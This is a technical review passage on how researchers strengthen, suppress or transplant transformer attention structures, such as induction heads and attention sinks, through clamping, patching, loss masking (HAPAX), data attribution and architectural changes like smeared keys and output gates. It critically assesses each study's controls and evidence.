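### Strengthening and weakening attention

A milder intervention multiplies selected attention weights by a constant. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list of 16, modulo 17. To get each answer after the first, the head has to attend to two particular numbers. Multiplying the attention to those numbers by 10 from the start shortened the loss plateau, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau much longer.

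Gopalani and Hu used linear attention, which has no softmax, so the weights don't have to sum to one. Reducing some of them therefore doesn't automatically increase the others, which avoids a problem with penalising attention. But if scores are multiplied by 0.2, the network can still compensate by learning scores five times as large, so this scaling can delay a structure but not prevent it.

Gopalani and Hu also supplied whole components from a trained network. Fixing the embeddings and attention weights at their trained values almost eliminated the plateau, but fixing the output layer with only the MLP or only the embeddings did not. They conclude that learning where to attend is the main bottleneck. The result for attention is good evidence for this, but the negative result for the MLP is weaker evidence because of the routing problem. A trained MLP depends on receiving inputs in a particular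 form, which the new embeddings and attention layer have to learn to produce.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a task on which a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the experimenters biased every head towards the correct attention pattern, the model learned the task in under 1,000. But the correct pattern identifies the relevant inputs, so here too the intervention supplied part of the answer.

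### Borrowing attention from another checkpoint

Attention patching copies attention patterns from another network, so the experimenter doesn't need to know the right pattern. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) train a reference network and save checkpoints during training. They then train a second network from the same initial weights, replacing its attention patterns with those that a chosen checkpoint produces on the same text. The second network still learns everything else.

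The two networks run side by side. At each layer, the reference network computes its attention weights and passes them to the network in training. The software blocks gradients through these weights, so the reference doesn't change.

Zucchet and colleagues trained their networks on invented biographies of 64,000 people. Each biography gave six facts, such as a birthplace and an employer, in randomly ordered sentences. Each network had eight layers and 44 million weights, not counting its embeddings, and trained for 16,000 steps. To test whether a network had learned the facts rather than memorised the sentences, they measured how well it predicted the same facts in wordings it hadn't seen for that person.

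The network first learned which answers were common, such as which cities appeared as birthplaces. Its loss then plateaued at the lowest value possible without information about individuals, and the network began to learn who was born where only later.

Patching showed that the attention patterns improved during this plateau. The new network learned better when its patterns came from a reference checkpoint later in the plateau, and it had no plateau when they came from a checkpoint after the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues argue that the plateau lasts until attention links each fact to the person's name. Before then, the error in predicting a birthplace is spread over irrelevant words, and little of it reaches the name.

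Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were an exception, and led to worse learning than patterns from an untrained network. At that stage the reference was attending mainly to words that indicate the type of fact, like "native of", and little to names. In suppression experiments, holding a network at an early stage of training can do more harm than holding it at its random start, because its early patterns may suit a different part of the task.

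The borrowed patterns might leak facts. A reference network that has learned everyone's birthplace could attend slightly differently to each name, and the new network could learn to decode those differences. Such leakage can't explain most of the result, because the patterns improved mainly while the reference network had still learned almost nothing about individuals.

Other limitations are harder to dismiss. Patching replaces the attention patterns of every head in every layer, so it shows that attention matters without identifying the head responsible. Zucchet and colleagues looked for that head separately and found that attention to names rose during the plateau, which fits their explanation but is only correlational evidence. They also ran the patching experiments with a single seed, and both networks started from the same weights. The shared starting weights probably help the borrowed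 patterns fit the new network, so patterns from another seed might work less well.

Patching suppresses learned attention patterns more completely than freezing query and key weights does. Dong and colleagues' frozen networks still formed induction heads, because the vectors entering those weights could change. With patching, the patterns come from a separate network that doesn't learn, so the network being trained can't alter them. Patching from step 0 therefore prevents it from developing any learned attention pattern, although the random patterns may still be of some use.

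### When a borrowed pattern does not fit

Attention patterns can carry much of the benefit of training from one image network to another. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) copied the patterns of a network that had learned to fill in missing parts of images. A new network trained with these patterns reached 85.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, compared with 83.0% without them and 85.7% when it inherited all the trained weights. The patterns gave the new network a great deal of information, about 10 million numbers per image. Li and colleagues checked whether it had merely relearned the original network's internal features, and found that its features were substantially different.

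In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 20 trained networks from 11 families. Attention from seven families helped, but the other four made the new network worse than training from scratch, by up to 5.1 percentage points. Those four families had architectural components that the new network lacked. When Qin and colleagues added randomly initialized versions of those components to the new network, the transferred attention helped. The components slightly harmed ordinary training, so they did not produce the improvement on their own.

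The largest failures need careful interpretation because Qin and colleagues' copying method differs from Li and colleagues'. Qin and colleagues copy the attention *weights* and freeze them, so the patterns can still change with the new network's activations, which could reintroduce the routing problem. But the same four families also failed when Qin and colleagues used a penalty to pull the new network's patterns towards the originals, which supports their conclusion that the patterns themselves were a poor fit.

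A drop in performance after clamping therefore doesn't prove that the network needed the structure it lost, because the imposed pattern may be unsuitable for that network. This is less of a concern when the pattern comes from an identical architecture, as in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, but an idealised pattern designed by hand could also be unsuitable.

### Parts shared between two strategies

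In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) used clamping to investigate why in-context learning sometimes appears and then fades. They gave each of 12,800 character classes a fixed label, but also included a labelled example of the correct class in every sequence, so the network could either use an induction circuit or memorise the labels. It used induction first, then switched to a hybrid strategy in which it remembered each class's label but chose only among the labels in the sequence.

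The second layer changed little during the switch, which suggested that both strategies used that layer. To test this, the researchers trained a network on sequences with random labels, where only induction could work. Normally the network got stuck on a long plateau, but it learned quickly when they fixed the second layer and output weights at their values from the end of the earlier run.

Those weights came from a network that had once used induction, so they might have retained traces of it. To rule this out, the researchers instead used weights from a network trained on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve. Induction still emerged when the weights were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that run, but not when they were taken earlier or later. Learning the hybrid strategy can therefore build a part that induction needs, at least for a while.

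The researchers fixed weights here rather than activations, so the routing problem applies. A poor match between the layers would make induction harder to learn, so it can't explain why induction emerged with weights from the middle of the run. But it might help explain why induction failed with later weights, a failure the researchers attribute to the second layer having become too specialised.

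They also extended the toy model to two strategies, induction and the hybrid strategy, which share *b* and *c*. Induction also needs *a*, and the hybrid strategy needs a fourth part, *d*, which takes longer to learn. A term in the loss makes *a* and *d* compete, and another constant gives the hybrid strategy a small advantage in the long run. In simulations, *a* grows first, then disappears as *d* replaces it, much as induction does in the transformer.

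Based on the model, induction should last if the hybrid strategy loses its long-term advantage. The researchers tested this by making the example in each sequence identical to the picture the network had to label, which made matching easier. Induction then persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer transformer.

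## Removing training data that builds the structure

Singh and colleagues made induction persist by changing only the training data, and changing the data can also weaken it. A network builds induction heads because copying from earlier text helps it predict repeated text, so an experimenter can weaken the heads by removing the repetition or by no longer rewarding the network for predicting it. This leaves the architecture and the forward pass unchanged, but the network usually learns other things from the same text.

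### Deleting, altering and masking

In the passage "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat still," a model can predict the second *cat* and the second *sat* by copying. An experimenter can deal with these words in three ways.

| Procedure | What the network reads | Predictions that count towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the document | Nothing from this passage | None |
| Alter the text | "The cat sat on the mat. The lamp sat still." | All of them, including *lamp* |
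| Mask the loss | The original passage | All except the second *cat* and the second *sat* |

Deleting a document to remove its repetition also removes everything else in it. The experimenter must then either train on less text or replace the document with others.

Alteration keeps most of the document, but the new word is both a prediction target and part of the context for later words. If the new word is random, predicting that the pattern will continue increases the loss. Training then discourages the network from predicting the pattern, in addition to no longer reinforcing it.

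Masking leaves the text intact, so the network can use the second *cat* to predict *still*, and the gradient from *still* flows back through attention to the position of *cat*. Parts of the induction circuit that also help with other predictions, such as previous-token heads, can therefore form despite the masking.

### Why a penalty was not enough

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) turned to masking in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* after other tools had failed. They first penalised the prefix-matching score on repeated random sequences. The network learned to avoid the pattern on those sequences but still copied in ordinary text, a possibility that Aoyama and Wilcox's check could not rule out.

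They then computed the penalty on the training text itself. The prefix-matching score fell on both kinds of text, but the network could still copy random sequences because it had learned to use information from a neighbouring position. In a third attempt, they reset a head to random weights whenever its score passed 0.3. Under this procedure, a model with 160 million weights formed about three times as many induction heads as usual.

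In all three cases, copying still helped the network predict the training text, and the network learned a way to do it. Şahin and colleagues therefore removed that benefit. They call their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text.

### Which tokens HAPAX leaves out

HAPAX masks a token if the same token has already followed the same predecessor earlier in the context window:

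masked positions = all j for which (x_{i−1}, x_i) = (x_{j−1}, x_j) for some i < j

loss = −(1/|U|) × Σ_{t in U} log p(x_t | earlier tokens)

Here U is the set of positions that remain. In the example, U excludes the second *cat* because *The cat* has already occurred, and the second *sat* because *cat sat* has. U includes the second *The* because it follows a full stop and the first one did not, and *still* because the earlier *sat* was followed by *on*.

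Şahin and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights on 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. The rule masked 31.7% of those tokens. They also trained a model with 2.8 billion weights on 52.4 billion tokens.

A rule that matches only exact repetitions misses near-repetitions. For example, *National* with a space before it and *National* without one are different tokens, but the ordinary model represents them by similar vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.84 (vectors pointing the same way have a similarity of 1). A stricter version of HAPAX, used only at the 1-billion-weight model size, masks a position when both tokens of the pair have a similarity above 0.3 to those of an earlier pair. This version masked 52.5% of the tokens.

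### How far copying fell

To test copying, Şahin and colleagues showed each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and checked whether it produced the 25th. At the end of training, the 1-billion-parameter HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, and that of the stricter version of HAPAX was 89% lower. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training. One head in the HAPAX model did, and its score rose gradually instead of suddenly.

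The effect extended to tasks in which the model must pick its answer from the prompt. When the task was to repeat the first of three listed words, accuracy was 94.9% for the ordinary model and 19.1% for the HAPAX model. For models with 2.8 billion weights, the accuracies were 72.3% and 32.6%.

Suppression was partial and may have weakened over time. After 5,000 steps, the HAPAX model copied random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. After 19,900 steps, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. If the ordinary model was still near 93.7%, the HAPAX model had reached about 32%, more than double its earlier accuracy.

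Şahin and colleagues suggest that some prefix matching survives because previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, and because a few later heads happen to start with weights that match in the right way. To test this, they took a partly trained network's output from an early layer containing previous-token heads and inserted it into an untrained network. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. This supports their suggestion, but the rise is far too small to explain a head that scores above 0.8.

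### A mask that punishes copying

Another explanation is the masking rule, which removes the positions where copying would have been right and keeps those where it would have been wrong. Suppose that, when a token recurs, the text continues as it did before 40% of the time. Ordinary training teaches the network to give the earlier continuation a probability of 0.4. HAPAX excludes those cases from the loss, so the best probability for that continuation becomes 0. A network that still gives it 0.4 has only 0.6 left for everything else, which adds −ln 0.6, or 0.51, to its loss at each position that is kept.

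HAPAX therefore rewards the network for finding the earlier continuation and avoiding it. A head that does this has the same attention pattern as an induction head but the opposite effect on the output. Consistent with this, six of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the token that should be copied, compared with two in the ordinary model. The HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating natural text also declined as training went on, which Şahin and colleagues also attribute to an incentive not to repeat.

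HAPAX probably does more than remove the reward for copying, and anyone who measures its effect by attention alone will mistake some heads that prevent copying for heads that copy. An experimenter could avoid this by also masking the positions where copying would be wrong, so that masking depends only on the preceding text. In practice this would exclude many tokens from the loss, since most of the common tokens in a 2,048-token window will have occurred before.

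### Was the baseline trained on as many tokens?

The main comparison does not control for the number of tokens that counted towards the loss. All 41.7 billion training tokens counted for the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model, but only about 28.5 billion counted for the HAPAX model.

Şahin and colleagues trained a matched control, masking the same number of positions in each window but choosing them at random. They ran this control only on a model with 1 billion weights and only for the first 5,000 steps, about a quarter of the full run. The numbers below are from step 5,000.

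| Model | Accuracy at copying random sequences | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random positions masked | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Losing nearly a third of the training signal evidently had almost no effect on copying, so the drop must come from the choice of positions. The control stops before the end of training, when Şahin and colleagues compare most other abilities. This limitation is less serious because the HAPAX model had fewer tokens to learn from, which should have made its abilities look worse.

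HAPAX has an advantage, though, because its loss gives more weight to predictions that copying can't solve. The loss is averaged over the unmasked positions, so these predictions make up all of it, compared with 68% in ordinary training and about 68% with random masking. If the HAPAX model does better on them, the reason may be the extra weight rather than the absence of induction heads.

### Which in-context abilities survived

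Şahin and colleagues tested 34 tasks they call abstractive, in which the model sees five examples and has to supply an answer of its own. For instance, it sees five countries with their capitals and has to name the capital of a sixth.

Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples and a model can answer correctly by copying it. The researchers therefore repeated each test with examples that did not contain the right answer. The table gives average accuracy for the models with 1 billion weights.

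| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitals (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying or answering from a passage (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
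| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

At 2.8 billion weights, the HAPAX model scored higher on both versions, 25.2% to 23.0% on one and 30.3% to 18.4% on the other. Şahin and colleagues conclude that abstractive learning can develop without the usual burst of induction heads.

The answer-excluded columns overstate the case for this. A model that has learned not to repeat what followed earlier in the prompt has an advantage when the right answer is guaranteed to be absent. The clearest example is judging whether a review is favourable, where the larger HAPAX model scored 28.8% on the standard version and 86.7% when the answer was excluded. If the only labels are *positive* and *negative*, as is usual for this task, then excluding the right answer means all five examples have the wrong label, and the model can answer correctly just by avoiding it. On the standard version, both labels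 usually appear among the examples, so the same habit would rule out both.

The tasks on word forms and translation are better evidence. Their answers hardly ever recur, so excluding the ones that do changed almost nothing. The HAPAX model did better on both groups of tasks at both model sizes. With 1 billion weights, it gave the right past tense 78.2% of the time, against 55.3% for the ordinary model. Avoiding earlier answers might rule out a few mistakes here, but it can't supply the correct word.

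The model trained with the stricter mask averaged 10.9% on the standard tests, about half the ordinary model's average, although translation improved to 7.9%. The mask discarded more than half of the training signal, including much that had nothing to do with copying, and no model was trained with a random mask of that size for comparison. The drop could therefore come from losing the signal for copying or from losing so much training signal overall.

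These results make it unlikely that a network needs the sudden, strong formation of induction heads to learn abstractive tasks. They do not show that it can learn those tasks with no induction heads, because copying never disappeared entirely. The main runs used one seed per condition. Two further seeds, run on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, gave the same broad pattern.

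### A score that mostly measures copying

The HAPAX results also cast doubt on the usual measure of in-context learning, the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. This measure jumped in the ordinary model when induction heads formed. In the HAPAX model, it worsened during training while accuracy on abstractive tasks rose.

Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the score using only texts where copying could predict neither of the two tokens compared. The jump vanished, and the models did not differ significantly. When the ordinary score falls after suppression, as it did in Aoyama and Wilcox's experiment, the network may have lost little more than its ability to copy.

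### Replacing parallel phrases with noise

Patterns other than exact repetition might also teach a network to learn from context. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for a broader pattern. (This is not the Chen group that studied SAS.) A parallel structure is a pair of phrases in the same context window that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". A text with several such phrases resembles a prompt with several examples of a task.

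To find the pairs, they used a model to test whether learning one phrase helps with the other:

1. Take GPT-2 Small and record the probability it gives to the last token of the later phrase.
2. Train it for one step on the last token of the earlier phrase.
3. Record the first probability again. The rise in its logarithm is the strength of the pair.

If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.12, for instance, the strength is ln 1.2, or 0.18. Testing every pair would take too long, so Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained on 128 earlier phrases at once. On a sample of 10,000 windows, these scores correlated at 0.71 with those calculated one phrase at a time. Paired phrases were 343 tokens apart on average.

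In the strongest pairs, they replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random token, at rates of 5% to 20%, and continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes on the altered text. A control group trained on text with the same number of tokens replaced at random positions. They then tested the models on nine simple tasks with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percentage points above guessing.

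| Model | Unaltered text | Random positions replaced | Parallel structures replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (345 million weights) | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 |
| Large (744 million) | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 |
| XL (1.6 billion) | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 |

Averaged over all four model sizes, replacing parallel structures reduced accuracy by 51% relative to unaltered text, while replacing random tokens reduced it by about 2%. The effect of random replacement varied widely with size. It improved the two largest models, so the overall average implies that it reduced the smallest model's accuracy by about 23%. At every size, accuracy was far lower after replacing parallel structures than after replacing random tokens.

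Exact repetition accounts for only part of this. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues left all pairs ending in the same two tokens intact, accuracy still fell by 38%. It fell by 82% on a task that only required copying the input, even though all the repetitions that would teach copying remained. They also retrained each model on 128 examples of each task, and the two altered groups then did about equally well. The models could still learn the tasks through training but had lost the ability to pick them up from the prompt.

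These experiments began with fully trained models, which could already learn from context. Chen, Zhao and colleagues chose random tokens because noise would make the models lose this ability. The results therefore concern what maintains the ability, and are weak evidence about what a new network needs to acquire it.

The control also matches only the number of random tokens. In one group, noise appeared where an earlier phrase would have helped with the prediction, so using the context increased the loss, while in the control group it could appear anywhere. Masking the loss at the same positions would separate the effect of losing useful examples from the effect of training on misleading ones. The experiment also didn't measure induction heads, so it can't show which structure mediated the damage.

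### Tracing a head to its training examples

The two methods above start from a guess about which text matters. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, instead calculate how much each training example contributes to a chosen head. They use influence functions, which estimate how a quantity would change if one example counted slightly more in training:

influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

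L(z) is the loss on example *z*, and *f* measures how strongly the head promotes the correct token on repeated random sequences. Both gradients cover only the head's weights. H describes the curvature of the loss, and its inverse corrects for some weights moving more easily than others.

Leaving H aside, suppose a head has two weights, and *f* rises by 3 for each unit of the first and by 1 for each unit of the second. If training on an example changes the weights by +2 and −1, *f* rises by 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, so the example helps build the head.

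Chen, Luo and Pan applied this method to Pythia, a public family of language models, using models with 14 million to 160 million weights. For the smallest model, they scored the influence of all 1,024,000 training examples from steps 1,000 to 1,999, when its induction heads form. Repetitive material such as XML files, LaTeX, program code and strings like "AczgAczgAczg" scored highest. The top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence.

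Retraining the models without the gradients from the top-scoring examples, which amounts to deleting those documents, weakened or delayed the induction heads. Leaving out the same number of random examples made almost no difference. Training on the top examples a second time made the heads form earlier. The examples selected for one induction head also affected the others, so these examples seem to build induction in general.

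Head scores eventually reached similar levels with and without the intervention. Chen, Luo and Pan describe the examples as necessary for the circuit, but a delay shows only that they speed up its formation. Later training may also have supplied the missing repetition, because the examples were left out only during the window in which heads normally form. Induction heads still developed when 95% of examples within a window were masked at random, so they need surprisingly little text, although the remaining 5% would have contained the usual proportion of repetitive documents.

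The random control rules out an effect of having fewer examples, but not an effect of losing a certain kind of text. For the experiments that added examples, Chen, Luo and Pan built a stricter control, matched for repeated word pairs and triples, subject area and entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the text is). Their selection still worked best. They report no such control for deletion, where random examples would contain much less code and markup than the selected ones.

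In the largest model, the induction score of the head used to select the data fell by 0.26, while other heads became stronger. Measuring only that head would therefore overstate the suppression.

Chen, Luo and Pan also found that in-context learning fell when they deleted the examples and rose when they repeated them, and they call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support it. The evidence is less direct because repetitive documents could teach a network to use context in other ways, so the deletion may have lowered both measures separately. They accept that hidden confounders remain possible. They measure in-context learning as the difference in loss between early and late tokens, which Şahin and colleagues found to reflect mainly copying. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because suppressing induction heads can reduce copying, which lowers this score, while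 abstractive learning continues.

### Word statistics and imperfect filters

Removing data also changes how often particular words appear in training. Deleting repetitive documents removes a large amount of code and markup, so the network would get worse at handling code and markup even if induction heads were not involved.

Masking has a similar but subtler effect. HAPAX masks every repeated pair of tokens, including pairs that a network can predict without copying. If *of the* occurs ten times in a window, only the first *the* counts toward the loss. The network therefore gets little training on common word pairs, and even learns that *the* seldom follows *of* once the pair has appeared in the window. A random mask doesn't control for this, because it removes common and rare pairs in proportion to their frequency.

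At 5,000 steps, the HAPAX model's validation loss was 1.09 higher than the ordinary model's. If the two models did equally well on unmasked tokens, the HAPAX model's loss must be about 3.4 higher on the 31.7% of tokens that HAPAX masks. It would then give the correct token about a thirtieth of the probability that the ordinary model gives it. Some of that drop comes from lost copying, and some presumably comes from lost knowledge of common phrases. Exempting pairs from masking when a model can already predict them from the previous word alone would reduce the second part.

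A filter can distort the result by removing too little or too much. The exact version of HAPAX leaves some near-repetitions in the training signal, so the structure may still form from them. The stricter version catches more of them, but at a threshold of 0.3 it also treats many unrelated tokens as the same. Şahin and colleagues chose that threshold because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Running both versions is useful because an ability that survives the stricter one is unlikely to depend on missed repetitions. When an ability survives only the exact version, as the word-form tasks did in part, either kind of filtering error could be the reason.

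### Indirect evidence left in the corpus

Even a perfect filter can fail to suppress the intended structure, because a network may learn it from other text. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) borrows the distinction between direct and indirect evidence from research on how people acquire language. Direct evidence for a construction is an example of it in use, while indirect evidence is other sentences from which a learner can infer how it works.

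Filtered-corpus training, which Patil, Jumelet and colleagues published in 2024, measures how well a network can learn a construction from indirect evidence. As *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) explains, the experimenter removes every sentence that contains the construction, trains a new model on the rest, and tests it on the missing construction. One filter removes sentences in which a prepositional phrase modifies the subject, such as "The keys to the cabinet are rusty". To choose *are* over *is*, the model has to match the verb to *keys*, not *cabinet*, although its training data contained no subjects of this form.

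The filtering had little effect on the models' grammatical judgements, presumably because they could combine what they had learned from sentences like "The keys are rusty" with what they had learned about prepositional phrases in other contexts. Similarly, Roland and colleagues' model learned a good deal about deadlines without training on any stories about them.

Removing the obvious examples of a pattern doesn't guarantee that the corresponding structure won't form. The models trained on filtered text might still have built the usual grammatical heads from the remaining text, so the experimenter has to measure the structure in them, just as in a frozen network.

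Filtering the training data also cannot prevent some structures from forming. An experimenter can recognise repetition and remove much of it, and the corpus will still be English. But almost every sentence contains the grammatical links that give rise to SAS. An experimenter can delete individual constructions, but deleting all the evidence for SAS would leave almost no sentences to train on.

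## Changing the architecture so the structure cannot form

Filtering can't remove the grammatical links from English text, but an architecture can rule out a structure whatever the text contains. A network that lacks the parts needed for a computation can't learn it, however long it trains. An architecture can also give the network an easier way to perform a structure's function, so that training no longer builds the structure. The two methods support different conclusions because, with the second, the network still performs the function.

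### Why the induction circuit needs two layers

A first-layer attention head computes its attention logit for an earlier token from the vectors at the current and earlier positions. No previous layer has added anything to these vectors, so each contains information only about its own token and position.

In Singh and colleagues' matching task, the correct label is 0 for the sequence "A 0 B 1 A" and 1 for "B 0 A 1 A". But in both sequences 0 is in second place, 1 is in fourth and the last token is A, so a first-layer head gives each label the same logit in both. If it gives 0 the higher logit in the first sequence, it also does so in the second, where 0 is wrong. Adding heads to the same layer doesn't help, because each has the same limitation. In a two-layer network, a previous-token head solves the problem by recording at the label's position the character before it.

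This argument rules out the standard circuit but not every solution. If an MLP follows the attention layer, one head could encode which character came first, two others could encode the labels, and the MLP could select one of the labels. That works for five tokens in fixed positions, but ordinary text would need a separate rule for every combination of positions. A one-layer model can also learn a cruder form of copying, in which a head raises the probability of tokens that have already occurred, regardless of which token should come next.

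In Olsson and colleagues' models with two or more layers, the usual in-context learning score (the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens) grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. One-layer models never made this jump. Olsson and colleagues consider this weak evidence by itself, because one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many ways. For instance, the jump might mark the point at which a network learns to combine its layers. Induction heads are only one of the mechanisms this would make possible, and a one-layer model can form none of them.

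### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues therefore made induction heads easier to build, by mixing the key at each position with the key at the previous one:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own *s* between 0 and 1. The first token's key stays the same because nothing precedes it. With *s* = 1 the head is an ordinary one, and with *s* near 0 each later position's key comes almost entirely from the previous token.

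In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, the query for *cat* might give a logit of 5 with the ordinary key for *cat* and 0 with every other key. An ordinary head then gives nearly all of its attention to the two occurrences of *cat* and 0.3% to *sat*. If *s* is 0.1, the new key at *sat* is mostly the key for *cat*, so its logit is 4.5 and it gets 91% of the attention. The head can then copy *sat* to the output, performing the full function of an induction circuit within one layer.

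If induction heads are the main cause of the jump in in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the jump too, and deeper models might show it earlier. If the heads are only one of several causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results fit the first prediction, since one-layer models developed in-context learning and deeper models developed it sooner than usual.

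Helping induction heads form tests the same causal claim as suppressing them. If they produce the jump, blocking them should delay or prevent it, and helping them should bring it forward. Helping has an advantage as evidence because almost any clumsy intervention can make a network worse, but few will bring forward one particular ability. The result from the network with only one attention layer also counts against the idea that a network first has to learn to combine layers. The change adds just one trainable number per head, so extra capacity can't explain the result.

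However, the experiment can't show that induction heads are necessary, because a network without them might gain the same ability in another way. Smeared keys also let a head attend to any token that follows a particular word, which could help with predictions that don't involve repetition. An experimenter could test for this by mixing in the key from two positions back instead, which gives the head similar flexibility but makes it attend to the token after the one it should copy.

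A bigger problem is that the outcome measure mostly reflects copying, as Şahin and colleagues found. The experiment may therefore show little more than that a network copies sooner when copying is easier. Olsson and colleagues themselves rate the evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where other mechanisms may also contribute or take over later in training.

### Attention sinks

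Many trained transformers give a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. This pattern is called an attention sink. The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no token is relevant, so the weight has to go somewhere. The network learns to make the first token's value vector small, so attending to it adds little to the output.

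Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, removed the sink by adding a gate to each head's output:

gated output = output × sigmoid(W x)

Here *x* is the vector at the current position, W is a trained matrix, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The gate multiplies each number in the head's output separately. When a head has nothing to contribute, the gate can now scale its output to nearly zero, so the head no longer needs a harmless token to attend to.

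The networks in the main tests had 15 billion weights, with about 2.5 billion active for any one token, and were trained on 400 billion tokens. The gate cut average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, fell from 6.026 to 5.761, so the loss fell by about 0.045.

The gate also made training more stable. When Qiu and colleagues trained a smaller network, with 1.7 billion weights, on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate removed most of the sudden spikes in loss. With the gate, a deeper network of the same size also tolerated higher learning rates, which set the size of each weight update. Doubling the rate from 0.004 to 0.008 raised perplexity from 7.421 to 9.195 without the gate, but only from 7.288 to 7.325 with it.

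The gate probably makes training more stable by shrinking some extremely large activations, not by removing the sink. The average of each layer's largest activation fell from 1,053 to 94, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations reduce rounding errors. They also tried sandwich normalisation, which rescales each component's output before adding it to the rest, and the ungated network's perplexity at the higher rate fell to 7.407. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that in networks with 7 billion weights, the same technique cut the largest activations from 3,818 to 520 and left the sink almost unchanged. Smaller activations therefore seem to be enough to stabilise training.

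Replacing softmax can also remove the sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes functions that let a head give zero attention to every token. It also cautions that the evidence on gating covers texts of up to 128,000 tokens and a model of 15 billion weights, both smaller than what companies now deploy.

### Does the gain come from losing the sink?

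The gate adds a non-linearity, which could improve the network by itself. An ordinary head multiplies each token's vector by a value matrix, averages the results using the attention weights, and multiplies by an output matrix. With nothing non-linear between them, the two matrices act as a single one, which limits what the head can compute. Qiu and colleagues tested several variants that help separate the effect of the non-linearity from the effect of losing the sink. The last column gives each variant's improvement as a share of the full gate's.

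| Change to the network | Attention to first token | Perplexity | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 | – |
| Full gate | 4.8% | 5.761 | 100% |
| One gate value per head | 7.3% | 5.792 | 88% |
| Same gate for all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 85% |
| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% | 5.820 | 78% |
| Head outputs rescaled to a standard size | – | 5.847 | 68% |
| Gate that can't fall below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 48% |
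| Gate that ignores the input | 36.4% | 5.917 | 41% |
| More heads instead of a gate | – | 5.953 | 28% |

The gate that can't fall below 0.5 is the most informative, because it keeps the sink almost intact but still brings nearly half of the improvement. Using the same gate for all heads leaves about two-thirds of the sink and brings 85% of the improvement. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't require the sink to disappear. The rest is hard to attribute, because limiting the gate to values between 0.5 and 1 both preserves the sink and weakens the non-linearity.

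A gate applied *after* the output matrix lowered perplexity by only 0.009. This supports the explanation based on non-linearity, since a gate there doesn't come between the two matrices.

Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, separated the two effects more directly. One mechanism, called a sink logit, lets a head attend to nothing:

α_j = exp(z_j) ÷ (exp(b) + Σ_m exp(z_m))

The extra term acts like an imaginary token with a value vector of zero and a learned logit *b* for each head, so any attention it receives adds nothing to the output. The other mechanism multiplies each value vector by a gate computed from that vector. The non-linear gate can filter out unhelpful content, but it can't depend directly on whether any content is useful for the current token.

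Wang trained networks of four sizes with each mechanism, using three seeds per design, and compared runs with the same seed. The table shows the average improvement in loss over an ordinary network.

| Weights (excluding embeddings) | Sink logit | Value gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0185 | 0.0113 | 0.0221 |
| 50 million | 0.0068 | 0.0094 | 0.0133 |
| 124 million | 0.0052 | 0.0091 | 0.0106 |
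| 350 million | 0.0103 | – | 0.0193 |

At 124 million weights, the sink logit cut attention to the first token from 6.0% to 0.5%. With the value gate, attention to the first token was 7.1%, but the loss improved at least as much as with the sink logit. So at the two middle sizes, the value gate's benefit can't come mainly from removing the sink.

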